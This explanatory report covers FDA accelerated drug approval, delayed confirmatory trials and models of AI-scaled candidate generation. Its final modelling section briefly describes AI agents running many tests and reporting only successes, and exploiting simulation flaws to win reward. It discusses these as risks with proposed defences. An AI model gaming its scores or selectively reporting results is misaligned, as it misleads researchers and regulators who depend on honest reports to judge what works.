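Patients who die while a drug is still in trials don't benefit if it turns out to work. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates this loss by multiplying a drug's gain in median survival by the number of people who could take it each year. Nivolumab added 0.27 years to median survival for patients with squamous lung cancer, and about 45,000 North Americans a year were potentially eligible. Approval a year sooner could therefore have gained about 12,000 life-years in North America, or 107,000 worldwide.

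These are upper limits, because they assume that every eligible patient receives the drug. They also cover drugs that turned out to work. A regulator has to decide before knowing whether a drug works, and delaying a useless drug by a year spares patients its side effects during that time.

Long trials may also prevent drugs from being invented, a loss that neither life-year estimate includes. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. One tested a drug in patients with metastatic disease, took three years, and had a private sponsor. The other tested a treatment for localised disease, took 18 years because the patients lived so much longer, and relied on public money. A US patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file at the time of discovery, so an 18-year trial can leave a company very little time to profit.

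The same pattern appears across cancer research from 1973 to 2011. Patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survived five years, were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Those with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long, were eligible for about 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

Long trials may not be the reason that cancers with better survival attract less research. Early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities, or patients with advanced disease may want new drugs more. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA routinely accepts surrogates such as blood counts, so trials need not last longer when patients live longer. Better survival was not linked to less research in these cancers, as would be expected if long trials deter companies. They also found that private research fell more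 steeply than public research as survival times rose.

The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) reports that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours, and that each year cut from the time to market raised investment by an estimated 7% to 23%. Patients seem to have benefited too. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

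Budish and colleagues used that difference to estimate what patients had lost. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, sets out the steps:

- The gap between blood cancers and other cancers implies a loss of 1.07 life-years per patient.
- Across all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, that comes to 890,000 life-years.
- At $100,000 each, those years are worth $89 billion.

That is more than ten times the gain Naci's team found over a decade, though for a much larger group of patients. The estimate is rough because it assumes that shorter trials would have helped patients with solid tumours as much as they helped patients with blood cancers, which may be easier to treat. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, for instance, biologists found an unusually good target, and that wasn't a result of using surrogates.

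The figure also doesn't measure what accelerated approval can achieve. The missing research is mostly on prevention and early disease, while accelerated approval in cancer often covers advanced disease, where survival trials are already fairly short. Extending early access to healthier people would reach more of the missing drugs, but CAST and Concorde showed how badly a surrogate can mislead in people with few symptoms. For this reason, Williams recommends using only valid surrogates, or publicly subsidizing research that takes a long time to pay off. Validation also needs public money because, as Institute for Progress notes, when one company pays to validate a surrogate, its competitors can use it for free.

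### When early approval pays

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a drug has a probability p of working. If it works, early approval gives patients a benefit B in each year of the wait, W, for the confirmatory trial. If it doesn't work, patients suffer a harm H in each of those years, and also during any delay, D, between the end of the wait and the drug's withdrawal. Early approval does more good than harm on average when:

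p × B × W > (1 − p) × H × (W + D)

The benefit counts only for W years because a drug that works would then have won approval anyway. The harm lasts longer because someone has to take a failed drug off the market. Rearranging gives the break-even probability, above which early approval is worthwhile:

p = H(W + D) / [BW + H(W + D)]

Suppose a year on a drug that works brings one unit of benefit, a year on one that doesn't does a quarter of a unit of harm, and the trial takes three years. Approving the drug before the trial gains three units if it works. If it doesn't work and withdrawal takes one year after the trial, patients spend four years on it and lose one unit. Early approval then breaks even when the probability that the drug works is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. If withdrawal takes nine years, the loss is three units and the break-even probability is 3 / (3 + 3), or 50%. With the same drug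 and the same evidence, the slower regulator needs to be twice as sure that the drug works before approving it.

| Delay in withdrawal | Break-even, harm = 0.1 | Break-even, harm = 0.25 | Break-even, harm = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 year | 12% | 25% | 57% |
| 3 years | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 9 years | 29% | 50% | 80% |

The record of cancer drugs falls within this range. In Liu and colleagues' cohort, 43% of indications had shown a direct benefit, and the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. With moderate harm and a one-year delay, early approval passes with either figure as the success rate. With a nine-year delay, it passes only if every conversion counts as a success. Most withdrawals come much sooner than nine years, but one non-cancer indication stayed on the market for more than 11, close to the 12 in the example.

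The break-even probability also depends on how long the confirmatory trial takes. With moderate harm and a one-year delay in withdrawal, it is 25% for a three-year trial but 33% for a one-year trial, because patients gain less from skipping a shorter wait. A regulator that can speed up confirmatory trials may therefore have less reason to approve drugs before those trials finish.

Large benefits can make up for poor odds. In a hypothetical group of ten drugs, each with a three-year trial, a one-year delay and moderate harm, only one works. The nine failures do nine units of harm in total. If the successful drug brings one unit of benefit a year, early approval gains three units and loses nine. If it brings five a year, as a breakthrough might, early approval gains 15, for a net benefit of six. Naci's results look somewhat like this second case, though the many weak drugs made early approval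 an expensive way to find the strong ones.

The model assumes that early approval doesn't change the trial, but patients who can already get a drug may refuse to join a trial that might put them in the control group, which would delay the results. The model also leaves out money and the incentive for research, which have opposite effects on the case for early approval. People also disagree about how to weigh benefit against harm. Some patients with advanced cancer accept uncertainty to get a drug sooner, while Naci and colleagues cite evidence that many want to be sure a drug prolongs life and that some would wait longer to find out.

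The delay D may be hardest to control for AI-proposed materials and policies, which often have no regulator to remove them if they fail. Unless failure is harmless, the break-even probability approaches 100% as D grows without limit.

### Setting the error rate by disease

Regulators could also adjust how much statistical evidence they require. In a conventional trial, a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, propose setting this limit separately for each disease. They use data on how much harm each disease does in the United States to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects and from rejecting a good one. They then look for the trial design that minimizes the expected harm to patients.

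Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same name gives some of the resulting error rates:

- pancreatic cancer: 27.9%
- cirrhosis of the liver: 16.6%
- hypertensive heart disease: 8.1%
- prostate cancer: 1.2%

By this measure, the FDA is far too strict about drugs for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about those for prostate cancer. The approach has an advantage over accelerated approval because the trial can still measure survival, though regulators accept a less certain result. But it has no built-in second check, so a drug that passes by luck stays on the market unless someone runs another trial.

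The harm from a looser threshold depends heavily on what share of candidate drugs work. Suppose ten of every 100 do, and trials are large enough to detect eight of them at the usual 2.5% false-positive rate. About two ineffective drugs would also pass. At 27.9%, trials of the same size would detect nearly all ten effective drugs but pass about 25 ineffective ones. For a disease that kills almost everyone within a few years, two more effective drugs might justify approving 23 more ineffective ones. The best threshold becomes stricter if AI systems propose many more candidates and a smaller share of them work, and looser if they propose better candidates.

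The FDA has been cautious about moving in this direction. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior evidence and could allow this kind of weighing. But the first design approach it offers is to calibrate the trials to the conventional error rate, as the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment.

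## Case histories: late, failed and disputed confirmatory trials

Accelerated approval's second check, the confirmatory trial, protects patients only if the company finishes it and the FDA acts on the result. Both steps can take years. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes three drugs whose approvals caused concern: Makena, aducanumab and eteplirsen. The inspectors examined FDA files on 24 drugs and had no such concerns about the other 21. They chose ten of the 24 because people they interviewed were worried about them, so the review can't show how common such cases are.

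### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. Its approval was based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Early birth was a surrogate for illness and death among newborns.

FDA reviewers doubted both the surrogate and the reliance on a single trial. According to HHS OIG, the agency told the company that it would not approve the drug without more trials, and the company formally disputed this. The FDA's statistician was persuaded only in the third round of review, on the understanding that a confirmatory trial would settle most of the remaining doubts. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011.

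Results from the confirmatory trial, which included 1,708 women, came out in 2019. Birth before 35 weeks was about as common with Makena (11.0%) as with placebo (11.5%), and the drug did not reduce serious complications in newborns. FDA advisers voted nine to seven in favor of withdrawing the approval, but the company refused to give it up. It argued that most women in the new trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of preterm birth than those in the first trial. It also called for further study and stressed that women had no other approved drug. The FDA replied that it could find no group of women in whom Makena worked.

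In October 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw Makena's approval. The company demanded a hearing, which took place two years later. Advisers at the hearing voted 14 to one for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal and about four years after the trial had failed. Around the time of the hearing, the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, complained that drug companies were not supplying the evidence the pathway requires, as reported in Citeline's *‘Industry Failing On Evidence Generation,’ US FDA’s Califf Says Of Accelerated Approvals*.

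The company's objection had some merit. Only 22% of the placebo group in the second trial gave birth before 37 weeks, so these women did face a much lower risk than those in the first trial, and a drug may work in one group and not another. But nobody completed the further study the company wanted during the dispute, while patients kept taking and paying for the drug.

### Aducanumab and lecanemab

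Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab received accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint after two large trials with the same design had already tested whether it slowed cognitive decline. Biogen stopped both trials early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The final data then showed a benefit in one trial but not the other.

The FDA asked 11 outside advisers about this evidence. Eight said the positive trial was not strong evidence by itself, one said it was, and two were uncertain. When asked to consider all the data together, ten said the FDA could not treat that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, on the grounds that aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It approved the drug by that route in June 2021 without ever having asked the advisers to vote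 on it. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

FDA staff were divided too. HHS OIG reports that the statisticians opposed any approval, because Biogen had designed the trials to test cognition and they saw no compelling link between amyloid and how patients fared. Senior officials favoured accelerated approval, citing the positive trial, results from similar drugs, and patients' pleas for a treatment. Two other groups of reviewers thought the evidence was good enough for regular approval.

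The officials' case was weak because a surrogate is most useful when researchers don't yet know the clinical outcome, and two trials had already measured it. Aducanumab cleared amyloid in both trials but slowed decline in only one. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues said one sign that an accelerated approval will turn out badly is this use of the pathway, as a "salvage option" for a drug that can't win regular approval.

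Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in certain clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. Researchers may therefore never learn whether the drug works.

Lecanemab, which Biogen helped to develop, also clears amyloid. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and converted this to regular approval later that year. Provisional use lasted only months because, before the accelerated approval, a confirmatory trial of nearly 1,800 patients had already found that the drug modestly slowed decline. In 2024 the FDA gave regular approval to another amyloid drug, donanemab. These results suggest that the senior officials were right to think clearing amyloid could help patients, but they don't show that aducanumab itself helps. The FDA based its regular approvals of lecanemab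 and donanemab on trials that measured decline directly.

### Eteplirsen and Elevidys

The dispute over eteplirsen was about how much a surrogate, in this case the muscle protein dystrophin, has to change. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin and gradually lose the ability to walk, and the disease is fatal. Eteplirsen prompts their cells to make a shortened form of the protein. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, typically have a shortened form at 10% to 50% of the normal dystrophin level, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to reach at least 10% to be reasonably likely to help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that treated patients had less than 1% and did no better on a walking test.

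The FDA's review team recommended rejecting eteplirsen. Its advisers agreed by eight votes to six, according to HHS OIG, and those who supported the drug mostly cited patients' testimony. But the director of the FDA's drug centre favoured approval because the disease was fatal and had no treatment. The director also argued that without approval the manufacturer, Sarepta, would lack the money to keep studying the drug and others like it. Another senior official formally disputed the decision, but the commissioner upheld it in 2016.

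The argument about money deserves some weight, since companies do seem to invest more in research when they can reach the market sooner. But early sales were supposed to fund the confirmatory trial, and eight years later Sarepta still had no results from it, though it had originally planned to finish in 2021.

Meanwhile, the FDA gave accelerated approval to three more Duchenne drugs between 2019 and 2021, two of them from Sarepta, based on similar changes in dystrophin. A reviewer of one of these drugs saw no clear evidence that it met the legal standard, but felt bound by the earlier approvals. The FDA had used an unconfirmed approval as a precedent for others. AI could make such precedents more harmful, because it can quickly generate many variations on an idea that a regulator has accepted once.

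In November 2025 Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its drugs that work the same way as eteplirsen. After 96 weeks, patients on the drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. The company still plans to seek regular approval.

Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne that costs $3.2 million per patient and received accelerated approval in 2023. The confirmatory trial measured movement on a 34-point scale, on which treated boys improved by 2.6 points and boys on placebo by 1.9. Chance could easily explain the difference. Some secondary measures looked better, including how quickly boys got up from the floor and covered ten metres. Families and patient groups argued that these gains mattered to them. The FDA accepted this argument, granted regular approval for patients who could still walk, and extended accelerated approval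 to those who could not.

Families are well placed to judge which abilities matter. Being able to get up without help is valuable to a boy, even if it barely changes his total on a 34-point scale. But Sarepta had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from the secondary measures, and when a trial has many of them, some are likely to look good by chance. The families' argument is a good reason to make such abilities the main endpoint of the next trial, but it is weaker evidence that Elevidys improves them.

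Several patients then died of acute liver failure. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta halt shipments, instead of following the usual procedure of proposing withdrawal. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency soon allowed treatment again for patients who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that evidence of harm often accumulates faster than evidence of benefit. They add that safety boards monitor patients in trials, but not patients who are prescribed the same drug. Nearly 1,000 patients had received Elevidys, yet families still had to weigh a known risk of fatal liver damage against an uncertain benefit.

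### Obeticholic acid

Confirmatory evidence can also be ambiguous. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that gradually destroys the liver's bile ducts. By 2024 the manufacturer, Intercept, had results from its confirmatory trial, in which the drug did not reduce deaths, liver transplants or other serious outcomes.

In response, Intercept pointed out that patients on the drug had done better than untreated patients outside the trial. This argument had the same weakness as the early case for lurbinectedin, since patients outside a trial may differ from those in it. The company also argued that some people in the placebo group had left the trial to take the commercially available drug, which could have hidden a benefit. That was reasonable, since crossover had hidden much of imatinib's effect. Some patients taking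 the drug also had serious liver injuries.

FDA advisers voted that the evidence did not support regular approval of obeticholic acid, and the agency refused to convert the drug's accelerated approval to a regular one. But it left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, halted trials of the drug and asked Intercept to withdraw it, which the company did. Kaltenboeck and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the drug should have stayed available for that long. They found that people in the field had become more willing to accept such flexibility than they were in 2021. Flexibility is harder to defend in this case than it would be for a drug that merely seemed ineffective, because obeticholic acid was suspected of injuring the liver, which it was supposed to protect.

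### How many trials are late

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that 104 of 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs involved.

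Most of the 104 were therefore not late, though some had probably not yet reached their deadlines. Companies that finished took 48 months on average, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Some delays were outside the companies' control. Citeline's *Excuses, Excuses* describes the FDA's explanations for about two dozen late trials, which in some cases included the COVID pandemic.

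The COVID-19 pandemic doesn't account for the longest delays. OPB's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) reported that Clolar, a drug for children whose leukaemia has resisted other treatments, had been on the market for nearly 18 years with its most important confirmatory trial unfinished.

The most recent count, Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, is more encouraging. It found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was just under five years. The number of Americans who might be eligible for each drug ranged from about 334 for a treatment for a rare sarcoma to more than 33,000 for the lung cancer drug adagrasib.

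This count isn't directly comparable with the inspector general's, because one drug application can have several requirements. When the FDA or a company withdraws a drug, its unfinished trial drops off the list, so a shorter list can result from more withdrawals or from faster trials.

The FDA often orders further safety studies of drugs with regular approval, and these can also run late. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, describes the case of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving it in 2021, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency approved it anyway and ordered a 300-patient study of its safety, including the risk of liver damage. Four years later the company had enrolled 21 patients, and the FDA was identifying dozens of cases of liver damage possibly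 or probably linked to the drug.

Hilzenrath found that hundreds of required postmarketing studies were behind schedule, and the FDA emphasises that most are on time. Both statements are true. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year and 489 were not. These totals cover all kinds of required studies, of which confirmatory trials are only a small part.

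The 70% figure is flattering because it includes studies that have barely had time to fall behind. Companies had not started work on 87% of the 252 requirements that the FDA set in 2024. The 316 requirements from 2018 are more informative. About six years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were late on 24%. A July 2026 article by Craven describes research with a more favourable result, in which companies had completed required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them.

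### Why companies have little reason to hurry

Confirmatory trials become harder to run once a drug is on sale, because patients can get it without joining a trial. Enrolment typically falls, and some patients already enrolled may leave, as Intercept said happened with obeticholic acid.

Companies also have weak financial incentives to finish confirmatory trials sooner. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year under accelerated approval, and its confirmatory trial has a 60% chance of success. The company loses those sales if the trial fails and the FDA acts at once. Getting the answer a year sooner then costs the company an expected 40% of $200 million, or $80 million. To make up for this, regular approval would have to bring in an extra $133 million in that year, since the company has only a 60% chance of getting it.

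The calculation also shows that companies gain most from delay when they have least confidence in the drug. At a 30% chance of success, the expected cost of an early answer rises to $140 million. This is another reason to treat a late trial as a warning sign, though delay alone doesn't prove that a company is stalling.

Penalties could change these incentives, but companies "face few consequences for delays", according to Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, quoted in HCPLive. Companies also don't seem to hold down prices while they gather evidence. GoodRx, a company that helps patients find discounts, found that drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other drugs, according to an NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2022).

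Insurers can make evidence more valuable to drug companies by refusing to pay without it. Medicare did this with aducanumab, which gave the makers of later amyloid drugs a strong reason to show a clinical benefit. But a company that expects too little revenue may abandon its trial, as Biogen did, and then nobody learns whether the drug works. Some companies also cannot fund a trial until they have a product to sell. An insurer might avoid both problems by paying in full only while a trial met its enrolment targets, since the company would earn revenue during the trial but lose full payment if it stalled.

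### The 2022 reform

Congress responded to the aducanumab controversy with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which became law on 29 December 2022. It changed accelerated approval in several ways:

- The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval.
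- A council of senior FDA officials oversees how the agency uses the pathway.

The first change addresses the enrolment problem because a company can recruit patients before they can get the drug outside the trial. Under later FDA guidance, a trial counts as "under way" only if it has a realistic completion date, has started to enrol patients, and is making progress that suggests it will finish on time.

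The record before the reform suggests this should help. According to MedPath's *Study Highlights Delays in Confirmatory Studies for Accelerated FDA Approvals*, companies missed the FDA's deadline for 37% of trials that were under way at approval and 61% of those that started later. Outside cancer, every trial that started after approval was late. Part of the gap may again arise because companies started trials early for the drugs they were confident in.

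Critics noted that the law often allows the FDA to act but doesn't require it to. An NPR report on KMUW (2023) quoted an expert who called the new powers "discretionary rather than mandatory". Undark's *Will New FDA Rules Help Dial Back Expedited Drugs?* (2023) reported doubts that the agency would use them.

The council's early record partly supports these doubts. It met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report that mentioned policy discussions without describing them. In its 2025 review, HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council. The FDA rejected the recommendation, so a future case like aducanumab's might not reach the council.

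### The reform in practice

Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals of accelerated approval. Of these, only the withdrawal of Oncopeptides' myeloma drug melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) came after the reform.

| Drug | FDA proposes withdrawal | Approval ends | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bevacizumab, for breast cancer | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
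| Pepaxto | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

Pepaxto's seven months are a clear improvement on Makena's 30 but not much better than the 11 months for bevacizumab, which went through the old procedure. The seven months also run only from the FDA's formal proposal to withdraw approval. The FDA had warned in July 2021 that patients on Pepaxto were dying sooner than the control group in its confirmatory trial, and Oncopeptides stopped selling the drug in the United States that October, well over a year before the proposal. The new procedure can therefore settle a dispute in months, but this case doesn't show that the FDA now starts it promptly.

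The increase in withdrawals also began before the reform. By September 2022, three months before the law, 18 of the 35 withdrawals since 1992 had come after January 2021, according to RAPS. Most companies give up an indication when the FDA asks. The threat of a faster withdrawal procedure may make them more willing, but the FDA's cancer centre had already begun to press them in 2021.

The FDA has also approved a drug before its confirmatory trial was enrolling. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 Americans. The manufacturer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had already laid off 30% of its staff after an earlier rejection. It planned to pay for confirmatory trials by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval, which would entitle the buyer to a faster FDA review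 of another drug. The FDA gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolment. If the agency had used its new power strictly, there might have been no drug and no trial, so an exception was reasonable. But it leaves patients relying on a small company to raise the money and finish the trial.

A year later the FDA was stricter with ifinatamab deruxtecan, a drug for small cell lung cancer from Merck and Daiichi Sankyo. The companies had applied for accelerated approval with results from 137 patients. Tumours shrank in 48.2% of them, and the responses lasted a median of 5.3 months, according to OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026). Adverse events associated with death occurred in 11.7% of patients. The FDA granted the application priority review in April 2026 but later told the companies that the data were insufficient.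 The companies withdrew the application in September, about two weeks before a decision was due. They lost their lead over several rivals as a result, according to Fidler's *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* (2026).

The FDA seems to have objected to the evidence itself, since the 2022 rule on trials under way can't explain this decision. The companies had nearly finished enrolling a trial that measures overall survival and has a target of 540 patients. In 2020 the FDA had accepted a lower response rate, in fewer patients, for lurbinectedin in much the same disease. The failure of lurbinectedin's latest trial in June 2026 may have made the agency more cautious about response rates, although it may also have been concerned about side effects.

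If ifinatamab deruxtecan works, that caution will hurt patients. The companies expect the main results of the survival trial in January 2028, and patients in the early study went a median of 4.9 months before their cancer progressed or they died. Few of those who might have taken the drug in late 2026 are likely to be alive when the results arrive. But the trial can now finish without competition from commercial sales, and it should show whether patients live longer on the drug than on existing treatments.

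## Modelling: what changes when candidates multiply faster than checks

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals in 29 years, about ten a year, so its officials could spend months arguing over a single drug such as eteplirsen. An AI system can propose thousands of candidates in that time. Simple models show how this volume could affect the reliability of a passed test, the quality of the best-scoring candidate and the number of failures in use.

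### False positives

Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidates, of which 10% work. The test passes 80% of the candidates that work (its power) and 5% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). So 80 of the 100 that work pass, as do 45 of the 900 that don't. A candidate that passes therefore has a 64% chance of working (80 out of 125).

Now suppose AI raises the number of candidates to 10,000 and the test stays the same.

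| Candidates | Share that work | True passes | False passes | Chance that a pass is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

A pass becomes less reliable if AI lowers the share of candidates that work, and more reliable if AI raises it. A larger number of candidates doesn't by itself change how reliable a pass is. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) describes this share as a property of how a field generates its hypotheses, and summarises a test by its power divided by its false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 16, so a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate works by 16. If 10% of candidates work, a candidate that passes has a 64% chance of working. If 2% work, the chance is about 25%. Most passes are false if fewer than about 6% of candidates work.

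The 2% case produces twice as many true passes as the original 1,000 candidates, but a worse overall result in the earlier model of early approval. With a three-year trial, moderate harm and a one-year delay in withdrawal, that model gives a gain of three units for each drug that works and a loss of one for each failure. If every pass went into early use with the same number of patients, the original candidates would gain 195 units overall. The 10,000 candidates would lose 10 units if 2% worked, and gain 6,850 if 30% did.

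Evidence suggests that AI could lower the share of tested candidates that work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas once someone carried them out. AI could also raise the share by rejecting weak candidates before anyone tests them. For drugs, success rates in clinical trials are the best guide to which effect is stronger.

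The share could also fall over time even if AI gets no worse. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check and learns from them. It tends to find the easy discoveries first, so new ones become rarer, while a fixed false-positive rate keeps letting failures through. They call this the contamination trap. If f is the largest acceptable share of false results among the passes, their formula for the highest tolerable false-positive rate is roughly:

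tolerable rate = power × (share that work / share that don't) × f / (1 − f)

In the original example, 36% of passes were false. To keep f at 36% when only 2% of candidates work, the test's false-positive rate would have to be 0.8 × (2/98) × (36/64), or about 0.9%. That is more than five times as strict as before, and a drug trial would need to recruit more patients to keep the same power. Avestimehr and colleagues add that if the system learns from its false passes, it may generate more candidates like them.

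A second test also helps. If researchers retest the 650 passes from the 2% case, with the same power and false-positive rate, about 128 true and 25 false ones remain, and a pass is now 84% reliable. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, show how these improvements compound over the stages of drug development. But this requires 650 second tests, compared with 125 for the original candidates. The second test must also catch the first one's mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading surrogate, a false candidate that passes one may well pass the other.

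An AI agent can also run many tests of its own and report only the successes. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes that 20 independent tests at a 5% false-positive rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive when no effect exists. It proposes software that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. This works only if the software counts every test, including those the agent doesn't report.

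### Choosing the best scorer

Researchers often can't develop every promising candidate, so they choose the ones with the highest scores. A high score can come from real quality or from a lucky error, and choosing the highest selects for both, a problem known as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Even if the bidders' guesses are right on average, the winner is likely to be someone who guessed too high.

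Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overestimate when values and errors follow normal distributions:

overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The last term, κ, is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal values, one for each candidate. It is about 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

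Suppose true value and error each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then σ is 1.41, h² is one half, and the winner's score is on average half true value and half error.

| | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of the winner | 3.55 | 5.44 |
| Average true value | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| Average overestimate | 1.77 | 2.72 |

The larger search finds a better candidate, but that candidate's score is also further from its true value. Testing 100 times as many candidates raises the top candidate's true value by only about 50%.

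Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded the model's accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing on questions not used in the selection removed the average bias.

A confirmatory trial does the same with new patients. Bevacizumab was approved because it delayed progression, but a later trial of the drug with paclitaxel found less than half the original delay. The winner's curse may explain part of that drop, since drugs with unusually good early results are more likely to be approved.

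Improving a screening test can help more than adding candidates. Scannell and Bosley note that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became perhaps 800 times more productive at making drug-like molecules. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a 0.1 change in the correlation between a screening test and patients' outcomes can offset a tenfold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates tested.

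The normal distribution gives a similar result, because the winner's average true value is κ times the correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.3, the winner among 1,000 candidates has an average true value of 0.97, while with a correlation of 0.4, the winner among only 100 averages 1.00.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good screening tests became redundant once they had led to good treatments, leaving researchers with diseases whose tests predict poorly. This is a hypothesis, and the rising costs have other causes too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite expensive trials and the growing number of existing drugs that a new one has to beat.

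More candidates can even make the winner worse if extreme errors are common enough. Suppose in the example above, one candidate in 1,000 has a faulty test that gives it a huge, meaningless score. Among 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance of such a fault, and the winner's average true value falls only from 1.77 to about 1.6. Among 10,000, at least one fault is almost certain, and the winner is then no better on average than a candidate chosen at random.

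Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true value and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are sufficiently rare, stricter selection keeps finding better candidates. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the benefit of selection disappears as the threshold rises. In the models they examined that score AI-written text, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they doubt that errors in practice are independent of true value.

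An AI system that searches for high scores may also actively find faults in the scoring. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting flaws in simulations to get a reward without solving the problem. Limiting how much an extreme score counts, or repeating the measurement, would reduce this risk.

Even a generally accurate model can mislead when someone uses it to choose the best option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts well on randomised data, but none of the benefit it predicts for the treatment it ranks highest is real. The search picks a treatment unlike most of those in the data, and the model is least reliable for such treatments. This is a particular concern for AI-generated discoveries because people value them partly for being unlike what came before.

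### The backlog

When arrivals and checks are in balance, the number of items in provisional use is:

backlog = arrivals per year × years each takes to check

If 20 new treatments a year enter provisional use and each takes four years to check, the backlog is 80. If AI raises the number of new treatments to 200 a year and each check still takes four years, the backlog grows to 800.

That assumes people can complete 200 checks a year. If they can complete only 50, the backlog grows by 150 a year without limit. Starting from zero, it reaches 1,500 after ten years, and an item joining the back of the queue would then wait 30 years for its check. If a quarter of the items work, as in the 2% case, more than 1,100 of the 1,500 don't work.

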